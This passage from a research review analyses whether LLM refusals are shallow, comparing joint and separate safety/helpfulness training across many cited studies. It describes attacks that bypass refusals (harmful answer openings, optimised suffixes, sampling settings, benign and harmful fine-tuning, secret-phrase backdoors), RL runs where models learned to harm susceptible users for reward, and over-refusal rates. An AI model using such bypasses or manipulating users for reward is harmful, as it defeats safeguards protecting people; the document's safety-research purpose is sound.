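Their results broadly support the routing explanation, but not the idea that the damage is confined to the last layers. Models that lost their refusals began to differ from models that kept them at a point 30% to 69% of the way through the network. In five of the eight models, the difference was visible by the halfway point.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning suppressed their refusals but left their detection of harm intact.

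### How easily refusals come back

If fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests in place, refusals should be easy to restore, and Guo and colleagues found that they were. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models that had been fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and fifty safety examples were enough for models fine-tuned on 5,000.

The researchers could also restore many refusals without changing the weights, by starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This reduced the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. They argue that a fixed phrase contains no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still be in the model.

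But base models, which have had no safety training, also tend to keep refusing when an answer starts with a refusal. So a fine-tuned model doing the same isn't evidence that any of its safety training survived.

Recovery from ten examples is better evidence, but it needs to be compared with training a base model on ten examples. If the base model learned to refuse just as well, quick recovery would show only that refusing is easy to learn. The researchers tested the recovered models on exam questions but not on harmless requests that sound risky, so some of the recovery could be indiscriminate refusal. Recovery may also have a side effect. After recovery from 5,000 examples with all weights trained, accuracy on BoolQ, an exam of yes-or-no questions, fell by 11 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen for the versions with 10,000 extra safety examples.

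### Whether refusal is unusually fragile

Any recently learned behaviour might fade when a model is trained on something else. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models were trained for safety and for another task in sequence, and safety suffered more when it came first. Ordinary forgetting would produce that result even if refusal were no more fragile than other behaviours.

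Guo and colleagues included two knowledge tasks that help separate the possibilities. They trained chat models on either SciQ or a set of questions about news articles, then trained them on the same 100 Alpaca examples. SciQ scores are percentages of correct answers, and the news scores measure how closely the answers match the reference text.

| Task and model | Released model | After training on the task | After 100 Alpaca examples |
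|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen2.5 7B | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News, Qwen2.5 7B | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The losses ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points, while attack success rates rose by 60 points or more in most of the same experiments. The researchers conclude that safety is especially fragile.

The knowledge tasks are a weak comparison, though, because the models could mostly do them already. Training on SciQ made Llama slightly worse, so its later drop was a loss of ability it already had. The only clear case of new learning is Qwen on the news questions, where training added 7.3 points and later training on Alpaca examples removed 1.5 of them. Qwen kept about four-fifths of that gain, which suggests that refusal is more easily lost than new knowledge, but this is one result from one model.

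Refusal also differs from these tasks in ways that have nothing to do with safety. The first few words largely determine whether an answer is a refusal, so a moderate change in their probabilities can reverse the outcome for many prompts. Every Alpaca example also shows the model complying with a request, which directly opposes refusing, whereas none of them teaches the model false science.

A fairer control would be refusal on an arbitrary harmless topic. Researchers could train a model to refuse all gardening questions as reliably as it refuses harmful requests, then fine-tune it on the Alpaca dataset with any gardening questions removed. If both kinds of refusal faded at the same rate, that would suggest safety refusals are no more fragile than other trained refusals. If the gardening refusals lasted longer, researchers would need to explain why safety refusals are more fragile.

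The results of extra safety training only partly fit the idea that refusal is a lightly learned habit. Increasing the extra examples from 256 to about 10,000 reduced Llama's attack success rate after fine-tuning from 85.7% to 59.6%. In Qwen it made little difference (72.4% compared with 67.5%), and both figures were worse than the released model's 63.6%. The larger set contained only harmful prompts with refusals, so a separate stage of pure safety training did not make Qwen's refusals last. But the released models had already learned both helpfulness and refusal, so this doesn't show how well refusals would last in a model that had never trained on both together.

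The choice of algorithm doesn't seem to explain the fragility either. Guo and colleagues also used DPO to give Llama safety training, which brought its attack success rate to 0%. The rate rose to 67% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and was 68% after 5,000.

### When later training uses reinforcement learning

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model usually learns from its own answers, and earlier safety training affects what it answers.

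In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied what happens when the reward favours harmful answers for some users. They trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. Another model simulated the user and rewarded answers the user would like. Half of the simulated users wanted encouragement for a bad idea or agreement with their political views. The researchers then measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

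The effect of model size differed across three settings. When the chatbot acted as a therapist for people with problems such as substance abuse, larger models behaved less harmfully, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models behaved more harmfully when a general chatbot advised people who were considering something harmful for the first time (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

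Eshuijs and colleagues also trained two base models of about seven billion parameters in the therapy setting. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models as large as the base models showed little or no harmful behaviour. The team concludes that safety training rather than size had protected the larger chat models.

The proposed mechanism is that the reward can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model writes one. Each model wrote five answers to a prompt. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of the five is harmful, compared with 97% if it does so half the time. A low rate of harmful answers does not protect the model in the same way during supervised fine-tuning on Alpaca, because the model has to imitate a compliant answer whether or not it would have written one.

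A scarcity of harmful answers, which may help to keep refusal shallow during safety training, here works in the model's favour.

The comparison with base models is limited because chat models differ from them in all of their instruction training, not only the safety part, and because the team made the comparison in one setting. Models that started out safe also did not always stay safe. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 showed no harmful behaviour towards the susceptible users at first, but by the end of training it was more harmful than the two smaller versions.

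Reinforcement learning may carry less risk when harmful behaviour earns no extra reward. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training with rewards based on automatically checked answers, as in maths and coding, improved reasoning without weakening safety.

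## Joint training compared with separate rewards and separate stages

Nearly all of the models in the fine-tuning studies had learned helpfulness and refusal together. To find out whether this made their refusals shallow, researchers have to vary how the two are combined. Several teams have separated the two goals in the labels, the reward models, the weights or the order of training. However, most of these experiments also changed something else, and most measured only how often the model's answers were safe, which doesn't show how deep the safety behaviour is.

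### Separate labels and an adjustable penalty

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated helpfulness from harmlessness when collecting human judgements. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for each goal, so they didn't have to decide which mattered more. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

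The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe or unsafe marks together, which gives its score a meaningful zero: harmful answers should score above it and harmless ones below. PPO then trained the chat model to

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. The team enforced the limit with a penalty (the Lagrangian method), so each answer in effect earns

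reward − λ × cost

The weight λ on the cost rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average is below it. Each response is scored as its reward minus λ times its cost. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1. At λ = 0.5, the harmful answer scores 1.5 and the refusal scores 1. At λ = 1, the harmful answer scores 1 and the refusal scores 1.5. The refusal scores higher when λ is above 0.75.

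Safe RLHF still trains the chat model on one combined number, and both goals still update the same weights, so it is a form of joint training with separate labels and scoring. Researchers can use it to test whether a single label or reward model causes problems, but not whether sharing the chat model's weights does.

The team started from Alpaca-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.45%. Some of those prompts were deliberate attempts to provoke harm, but both figures are averages over the whole set.

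For comparison, Dai and colleagues took the answers from the first round, asked crowdworkers for one overall preference per pair, and ran ordinary PPO on the result. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the overall preference. Two people guessing would agree half the time. If workers make independent mistakes at the same rate, a single label is right about 81% of the time for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for overall preference. The combined labels were noisier, but not drastically.

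The model trained on combined labels became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The two runs differed in more than their labels, because Safe RLHF also used the safe or unsafe marks, a second scoring model and an adjustable penalty.

Two further experiments show that these extras contributed to the gain, so it didn't come from separate labels alone. In one, the team kept both scoring models but fixed the weight on cost at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 gave smaller gains than the adjustable weight. In the other, the team used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and harmlessness improved much less. The team didn't test a single reward model trained on both sets of separate labels, the approach Bai and colleagues used in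 2022, so the comparison can't show whether the combined labels or the single reward model limited harmlessness.

### The same comparison with more data

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *PKU-SafeRLHF* with a new dataset of 166,800 preference pairs. Several of them had also worked on Safe RLHF, so this is not an independent replication. They trained three Alpaca models, built on different generations of Llama, either with ordinary reinforcement learning on combined labels or with Safe RLHF on separate labels. They also ran Safe RLHF on BeaverTails, an older dataset with separate labels. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat those of its starting model, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness.

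| Starting model | BeaverTails, separate labels | New dataset, combined label | New dataset, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8% / 83.7% | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7% / 63.8% | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9% / 77.1% | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

On the new dataset, separate labels added 3 to 6 points of helpfulness and 0.4 to 6 points of harmlessness. The training algorithm changed along with the labels, as in 2023.

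The choice of dataset made a bigger difference than separating the labels. Combined labels on the new data beat separate labels on the old data for both goals in all three models, by as much as 25 points for harmlessness. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from better data.

These win rates are also averages, so they say little about depth.

### Llama 2's two reward models

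Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for a similar reason. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on training its Llama 2 models, argues that a single reward model may have difficulty doing well on both, because it has to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as pick the better answer. Meta also gave annotators different guidelines for each goal.

However, both reward models learned from a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model's training data included some of the safety comparisons, and a tenth of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. That tenth improved the safety model, especially on pairs in which both answers were safe.

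| Test pairs | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one answer significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one answer significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The helpfulness reward model was 7 points more accurate than the safety reward model on helpfulness pairs, while the safety model led by less than 2 points on safety pairs. Meta suggests that tension between the two goals may explain this pattern, but a model trained mostly on one kind of pair should do better on that kind even if the goals are compatible. A reward model trained on an even mix of the same data would have been a better baseline.

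For reinforcement learning, Meta turned the two scores back into one:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

If an answer to an ordinary prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, its reward is therefore 0.1. At this threshold, the safety model caught 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. The recipe Yuan and colleagues describe multiplies the two scores instead.

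*Llama 2* does not compare chat models trained with one and two reward models. However, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained with two, and its refusals proved shallow in several of the experiments on opening tokens, pruning and benign fine-tuning. A single reward model is therefore not necessary for refusal to be shallow by the token, weights and durability measures, though using one might have made this model's refusals even shallower.

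The Llama 2 result doesn't clear joint training in general, because Meta still trained one chat model on both goals.

### Separate rewards tested under attack

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained with separate rewards against deliberate attacks, which comes closer to the carry-over measure than average safety does. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason before answering, on 2,000 harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts. For harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation tool rated each answer for several kinds of harm. The answer got full marks if every rating was below 0.1, and otherwise it scored 1 minus the highest rating. For the other prompts, a general preference model scored how well the answer did the task.

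The team compared this with using the preference model for every prompt. They measured how often each model withstood four kinds of automated attack and how often it answered harmless prompts from XSTest. Separate rewards gave a better trade-off between the two. But the single-reward version did not use the moderation tool, which specialises in detecting harm, so the improvement could have come from better harm detection rather than from separating the rewards.

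Kim and colleagues also tried training on harmful prompts alone, with only the safety reward. The reward soon levelled off, the model's responses became much shorter, and it began to refuse harmless and ambiguous requests. As in Xue and colleagues' experiment, the model learned a crude form of refusal when there was no competing helpfulness data, and adding harmless prompts was part of the fix.

Later work has separated the rewards further while keeping one training run. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* scores the reasoning and the final answer separately, and reports a better trade-off than Kim and colleagues achieved. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a reward that puts safety first on harmful prompts. On benign prompts, the reward is the lowest of several scores, so a very safe but useless answer still gets a low reward.

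The same method applies the drift penalty only to benign prompts, which removes a pressure towards shallow refusal that does not come from helpfulness data. An experiment that varied only this penalty, with the data and rewards fixed, would show how much the penalty contributes.

### Training separate models and adding their weights

Developers can also train a different model for each goal and combine them afterwards. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, started from one instruction-tuned model and trained four copies with DPO on the PKU-SafeRLHF data. One copy learned from the helpfulness labels and another from the same labels reversed, which made it deliberately unhelpful. The other two did the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the weights of each opposed pair gives a preference vector:

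helpfulness vector = helpful model − unhelpful model

harmlessness vector = harmless model − harmful model

final model = starting model + helpfulness vector + harmlessness vector

A developer can scale either vector up or down without retraining. The table compares this method with three others on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored the answers. The last column shows refusals of factual questions that the model had no reason to refuse.

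| Method | How it combines the goals | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | One PPO run with a reward and a cost | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | Separate PPO runs, then merged weights | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safety-first DPO | One DPO run with one label per pair | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |
| Preference vectors | Separate DPO runs, then added vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

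When people ranked the answers, preference vectors had a win rate of 77.5% for helpfulness, compared with 31.8% for Safe RLHF. For harmlessness, the rates were 52.2% for preference vectors and 55.0% for Safe RLHF.

Preference vectors refused half as many harmless questions as Safe RLHF, but the training algorithm seems to explain this better than separate training does. Reward Soup also trains a separate model for each goal, and it refused them almost as often as Safe RLHF. When Liang and colleagues built their preference vectors with PPO instead of DPO, refusals of harmless questions rose from 10.1% to 69.8%.

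Safety-first DPO is a fairer comparison because it uses the same algorithm and dataset in a single joint run. It trains the model to prefer the more helpful answer when both answers in a pair are safe, and the more harmless one otherwise. Preference vectors scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but produced a few more refusals. This is the best evidence here that training the goals separately improves average safety.

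Preference vectors also move the weights further, so part of the improvement may come from taking a larger step. In Llama 3.1 8B, the updates from ordinary and reversed labels had a cosine similarity of about −0.7. If both updates had length 1, subtracting one from the other would give a vector of length √(2 + 2 × 0.7), or about 1.8.

Liang and colleagues reduced this problem in one ablation by leaving out the reversed labels and adding only the updates from the helpful and harmless models. Harmlessness, measured here on a different scale by a trained scoring model, was 1.27, compared with 3.25 for the full vectors and −0.45 for safety-first DPO. Much of the advantage over full joint training remained. But even this version combines two complete training runs, while the joint baseline had one. A joint run with more training, or with its weight change scaled up, would show how much of the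 remaining gap comes from separation.

Training the goals separately did not remove the conflict between them either, because it reappeared when the team combined the vectors. Adding vectors for honesty and psychological support to a smaller Llama model lowered its harmlessness score from 3.59 to 2.67 and its helpfulness score from 1.39 to 1.01. The team measured average harmlessness on public prompt sets, not whether the model would still refuse after a harmful opening or later fine-tuning.

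### Whether competing goals dilute the safety signal

*Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) argues most directly that joint training makes refusal shallow. It describes the choice between refusing and complying as a yes-or-no classification that ordinary training never sets as an explicit task. The model has to learn it from examples that also teach tone, style and phrasing, so the safety signal is "diluted by other competing objectives".

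Suppose the chosen answer in a preference pair refuses a harmful request and is also shorter and more polite than the rejected one. The label doesn't indicate which of these differences matters, and the model can lower its loss by learning any of them. It may then refuse straightforward harmful requests, where all the usual cues agree, but refuse less consistently when an attacker makes the cues conflict. More training on similar pairs might not help, because their labels would be ambiguous in the same way.

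Li and Kim support the argument with measurements on Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Mistral chat model. Over the first 100 tokens of an answer, both models' next-token probabilities were more spread out under attack than on direct harmful requests, and most spread out when the attack hid the request inside nested stories. Li and Kim interpret this as hesitation about whether to refuse. However, unusual prompts might spread out any model's probabilities, so the measurement needs a control with equally convoluted harmless prompts.

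Their remedy gives the classification its own token, placed at the start of the input. A small added layer reads the activations at this token and labels the text benign or malicious. Training minimises

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × classification loss

with λ at 0.1 or 0.01 during fine-tuning. The token then affects the answer in two ways. The model can draw on its activations while writing, and a decoding rule acts on its verdict. If the classifier labels the request malicious, the rule starts the answer with "Sorry, I cannot fulfill your request because" and the model continues from there. If the request seems benign, the classifier keeps checking the most recent tokens of the answer, and the rule inserts the same words after about three malicious verdicts in a row.

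Li and Kim fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B base model on 29,600 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals. They compared the resulting model with one that had ordinary SFT on the same examples, one that also had DPO on extra safety preferences, Meta's chat model, and a model trained with Qi and colleagues' method for deepening refusal. The attacks included harmful openings, optimised suffixes and changes to the sampling settings, so the tests measure the depth of refusal more directly than average safety does. Attack success rates were as high as 93% with plain SFT, but below 1% on many attacks with Li and Kim's model. Their model's rate on the nested-story attack was 6%, which was worse than the DPO model's.

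The decoding rule makes these results hard to interpret. Even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, and Zhang and colleagues restored refusals mid-answer without any extra training. A detector that inserts a refusal at the right moment should therefore defend a model whose own refusals are still shallow.

One of Li and Kim's checks suggests that this happened. When they left out the classification token at run time, direct harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded 1.15% of the time, the same as for the plain SFT model. On HEx-PHI, the rates were 3.0% and 3.3%. Learning the separate objective had hardly changed how the model refused without the token. But these rates are so low that they leave little room for improvement, and the check didn't include jailbreaks, where a deeper change would be easier to see.

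The token has some influence even without the decoding rule. When Li and Kim switched the rule off and inserted a harmful instruction into the answer to a cooking question, attention to the token affected how the model continued. To separate the two effects, they could have given the plain SFT model an external harm classifier and the same decoding rule. If that model resisted attacks equally well, the intervention during decoding would explain the resistance.

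The experiment also kept the competing goals, since half of the examples were ordinary instructions for both the new model and the SFT baseline. A test of dilution would vary the amount of ordinary data, or remove style differences from the preference pairs, and measure depth each time. Li and Kim used attack success as their only measure of safety and did not evaluate the Llama model's helpfulness, so some of its resistance may come from refusing too much.

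Competing goals, if they dilute anything, are more likely to weaken the connection between recognising harm and refusing than the recognition itself. Only this version of the dilution argument fits the evidence from inside other models, which still recognised harm under some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied and after the benign fine-tuning that Cao and colleagues studied. Li and Kim's token and decoding rule reinforce the connection between recognition and refusal.

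### Safety first, helpfulness first or both at once

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) compares separate stages with joint training. Plaut trained models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one then the other in both orders, and on both at once. The models acted as agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools' responses.

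Safety in these tasks mostly means acting carefully on legitimate requests rather than refusing. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing medication order. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose. In another task, the user wants a fire crew sent to a burning building, and refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

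Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 models and had two evaluator models score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut then turned pairs of attempts with clearly different scores into preference data for DPO. In the joint runs, the preferred attempt had the higher average of its safety and helpfulness scores. Plaut trained four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, using the evaluator that had not supplied the training scores. The table shows the published results for runs with a drift setting β of 0.05, averaged over the four models and both evaluators.

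| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |

To measure how much safety training survived the later helpfulness training, Plaut defined

persistence = [safety(safety, then helpfulness) − safety(helpfulness only)] / [safety(safety only) − safety(helpfulness only)]

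A value of 1 means that helpfulness training removed none of the safety gain, and 0 means that it removed all of it. For Llama 3.1 8B the three safety scores were 2.39, 1.50 and 2.46, which gives (2.39 − 1.50) / (2.46 − 1.50), or 0.93. The average over the four models was 0.84. When safety training came after helpfulness training instead, the equivalent figure was only 0.11.

Persistence measures durability, and 84% looks very different from the collapse of refusals after benign fine-tuning. However, the helpfulness training was weak. On its own it barely changed average helpfulness (2.21 compared with 2.22), so it couldn't be expected to undo much. It did raise helpfulness slightly, from 1.48 to 1.62, in models that had already had safety training. Plaut acknowledges that ineffective helpfulness training could explain the result.

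The helpfulness data also conflicted little with safety. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated across the attempts in the dataset (R² = 0.01), so preferring the more helpful attempt did not generally mean preferring the less safe one. The Alpaca examples, in contrast, directly conflict with refusing.

The joint runs did no worse than the separate stages. Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, and the points lay close to one downward line, with an R² of 0.77. Joint training gave another point on that line, as the similar scores in the last three rows of the table suggest. A model can do well on both goals in these tasks, since GPT-5.1 averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety. None of the training arrangements, including the ones that kept the goals apart, produced that kind of behaviour.

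The comparison may understate what joint training can do because its datasets were smaller. The joint datasets had 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while the single-goal datasets had between 10,151 and 13,380. Plaut partly compensated by training on the joint data three times instead of once.

The order of training examples can also affect safety in chat models. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, presenting the preference data in stages lowered the attack success rate by 16.5 points compared with standard DPO, while MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Any comparison between separate stages and a single mixed run therefore has to account for ordering.

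In Plaut's design, some models had safety training and then helpfulness training, but none had joint training followed by the same helpfulness stage. Adding that run would test whether joint training makes safety less durable. If the jointly trained models lost more of their safety gain in the helpfulness stage than the models first trained on safety alone, with the amount of safety data held equal, that would be direct evidence against mixing the goals. Repeating the experiment with refusals instead of careful tool use would test the claim about chat models.

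## Making refusal deeper while training stays joint

None of the comparisons between joint and separate training isolates the effect of mixing the two goals, but there is another way to test part of the claim. If developers can deepen refusal while still training the model on helpfulness, joint training alone isn't enough to make refusal shallow. It could still contribute, because separate training might produce even deeper refusal.

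### Practising recovery from a bad start

Qi and colleagues thought refusal was shallow partly because the training data lacked answers that begin to help with something harmful and then refuse, so they created some.

They took 256 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the refusal alone. The other half, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer in front of the refusal and trained the model only on the refusal that followed. In their example, an answer to a request for bomb-making instructions gets partway through its first step and then breaks off into a refusal. They mixed these recovery examples with ordinary instructions from Alpaca and minimised

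0.2 × loss on refusals + 0.8 × loss on ordinary answers

The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. The sampling attack tries many settings for how randomly the model picks its words, then keeps the most harmful answer.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
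| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's divergence from its base version also rose at later positions in harmful answers, so refusal became deeper by the output-token measure. Ordinary helpfulness fell only slightly, with the model's AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

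The results for harmful openings are the least surprising, because the model was trained on openings of up to 100 tokens. The other two attacks look nothing like the training examples, so the results for them are better evidence that refusal generalised, although optimised suffixes still worked almost one time in five. The training examples also leave out the case that Lyu and colleagues stress, in which a harmful passage interrupts a refusal already under way.

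Ordinary data had four times the weight of refusals in this objective, so the result counts against the view that mixing is enough to keep refusal shallow. But Llama-2-7B-Chat had generated the ordinary answers itself and already assigned them high probability. Training on them mostly preserved its existing behaviour and would have weakened refusal less than training on new helpful behaviour. Qi and colleagues also had to start from the finished chat model because Meta's alignment data isn't public. They showed that shallow refusal can be deepened afterwards with ordinary data in the mix, but not that a full joint run from a base model would produce deep refusal.

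Recovery training also made refusal more durable. After fine-tuning on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, the attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original chat model. Deliberate attacks still worked. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model. A backdoor attack, which trains the model to comply when a prompt contains a secret phrase, succeeded 80.0% of the time.

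Changing the order of the data can also make models more resistant to harmful openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports this effect from staged DPO, which suppressed harmful tokens throughout the answer.

### Protecting the first five tokens

The second remedy from Qi and colleagues applies during later fine-tuning. It leaves refusal as it is and stops the opening tokens from changing much. The method multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by

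weight = 2 / (1 + (p_now / p_before)^β)

where p_before is the original chat model's probability for that token and p_now is the current one. At the start the two are equal and the weight is 1, so training proceeds normally. As a token becomes more likely than it was, its weight falls, and β sets how quickly. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 later on.

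With this limit, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Gemma's rate was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%. The models still learned new tasks about as well as without the limit, although Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Applying the same limit to every token, rather than focusing on the early ones, worked less well. Setting β to 0.1 for every token left the attack success rate at 86.2%, while setting it to 2 cut the rate to 0.5% but also cut maths accuracy to 2.1%.

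In these comparisons, the limited runs also differed in using a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues tested the limit and the warm-up separately on Llama.

| Fine-tuning data | Neither | Warm-up only | Limit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
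| SQL (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Against harmful examples, the limit did most of the work. On Samsum, the warm-up did nearly all of it.

Qi and colleagues' account of benign fine-tuning may explain why a warm-up helps. Chat models assign very high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but task data usually begin directly with the answer. The first updates to the opening tokens are therefore large, and may disturb refusals as a side effect. In a run of more than 600 steps on Samsum, the attack success rate had reached 22.1% after ten steps and was 25.5% at the end. Some of the fragility seen after benign fine-tuning may therefore come from large first updates, which are easy to avoid.

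The limit only makes refusal more durable. Refusal stays as shallow as before by the output-token measure, and a harmful opening should bypass it just as easily. The limit also protects only models whose fine-tuning the developer controls, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

### Imitation, reasoning and preferences

Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. Using base models avoids the problem of earlier safety training. Plain SFT trained the models to imitate answers to 16,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. Reasoning SFT used the same prompts, but GPT-4o had added an explanation of why each request was safe or harmful. The third method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), trains a model to imitate the better answer in each pair while lowering the odds of the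 worse one.

The table gives three percentages for each model. The first is the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of 420 harmful requests made either directly or in one of six disguises, such as role play or a simple cipher. The second is the attack success rate on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, which are more varied. The third is the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
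|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 55.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 59.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Plain SFT | 34.3 / 47.8 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 44.2 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 35.3 / 62.4 |
| Reasoning SFT | 6.7 / 45.3 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 38.6 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 21.8 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 3.4 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 18.8 / 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of SFT, because they used the same prompts in the same proportions. Adding explanations reduced both successful attacks on StrongREJECT and over-refusal in all three models. Refusing more often would have reduced successful attacks but increased over-refusal. The models' ability to tell helpful prompts from harmful ones therefore didn't depend only on the mixture of the two.

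The improvement carried over poorly to WildJailbreak, where Llama's rate fell by only 2.5 points and Qwen's did not fall. By the carry-over measure, reasoning deepened refusal much more for StrongREJECT's disguises than for WildJailbreak's varied attacks.

ORPO did better on both sets of attacks, but it was trained on different data. Matching the safety prompts with the original BeaverTails dataset gave 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, and Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many ordinary instructions remained. If safety prompts made up a larger share of the training data, that alone could have lowered the attack success rates, and ORPO's results would be weaker evidence about joint training.

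The ORPO models may also have become less capable. On 200 four-option MMLU questions, the Llama version scored 28.5%, compared with 35.5% after plain SFT and 25% for guessing. A model that struggles with exam questions might also fail to produce an answer that counts as harmful, even when it doesn't refuse.

### How refusal's internal form changed

Nguyen and colleagues also found that, in all three models, the refusal directions from plain SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle-to-late layers after plain SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after reasoning SFT.

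To find the components responsible, the team copied activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones, one attention head or feed-forward block at a time, within the five most influential layers. A score of 1 means copying a single component fully turned the model's preference for refusing into a preference for complying. A negative score means the component had been making refusal less likely.

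After plain SFT, the strongest component in Llama was an attention head that opposed refusal, at −0.33. Reasoning SFT weakened this head to −0.20 and made the last layer's feed-forward block dominant, at +0.90. ORPO weakened the head further, to −0.15, and spread the effect over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread evenly after plain SFT and ORPO, but not after reasoning SFT. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated after all three methods.

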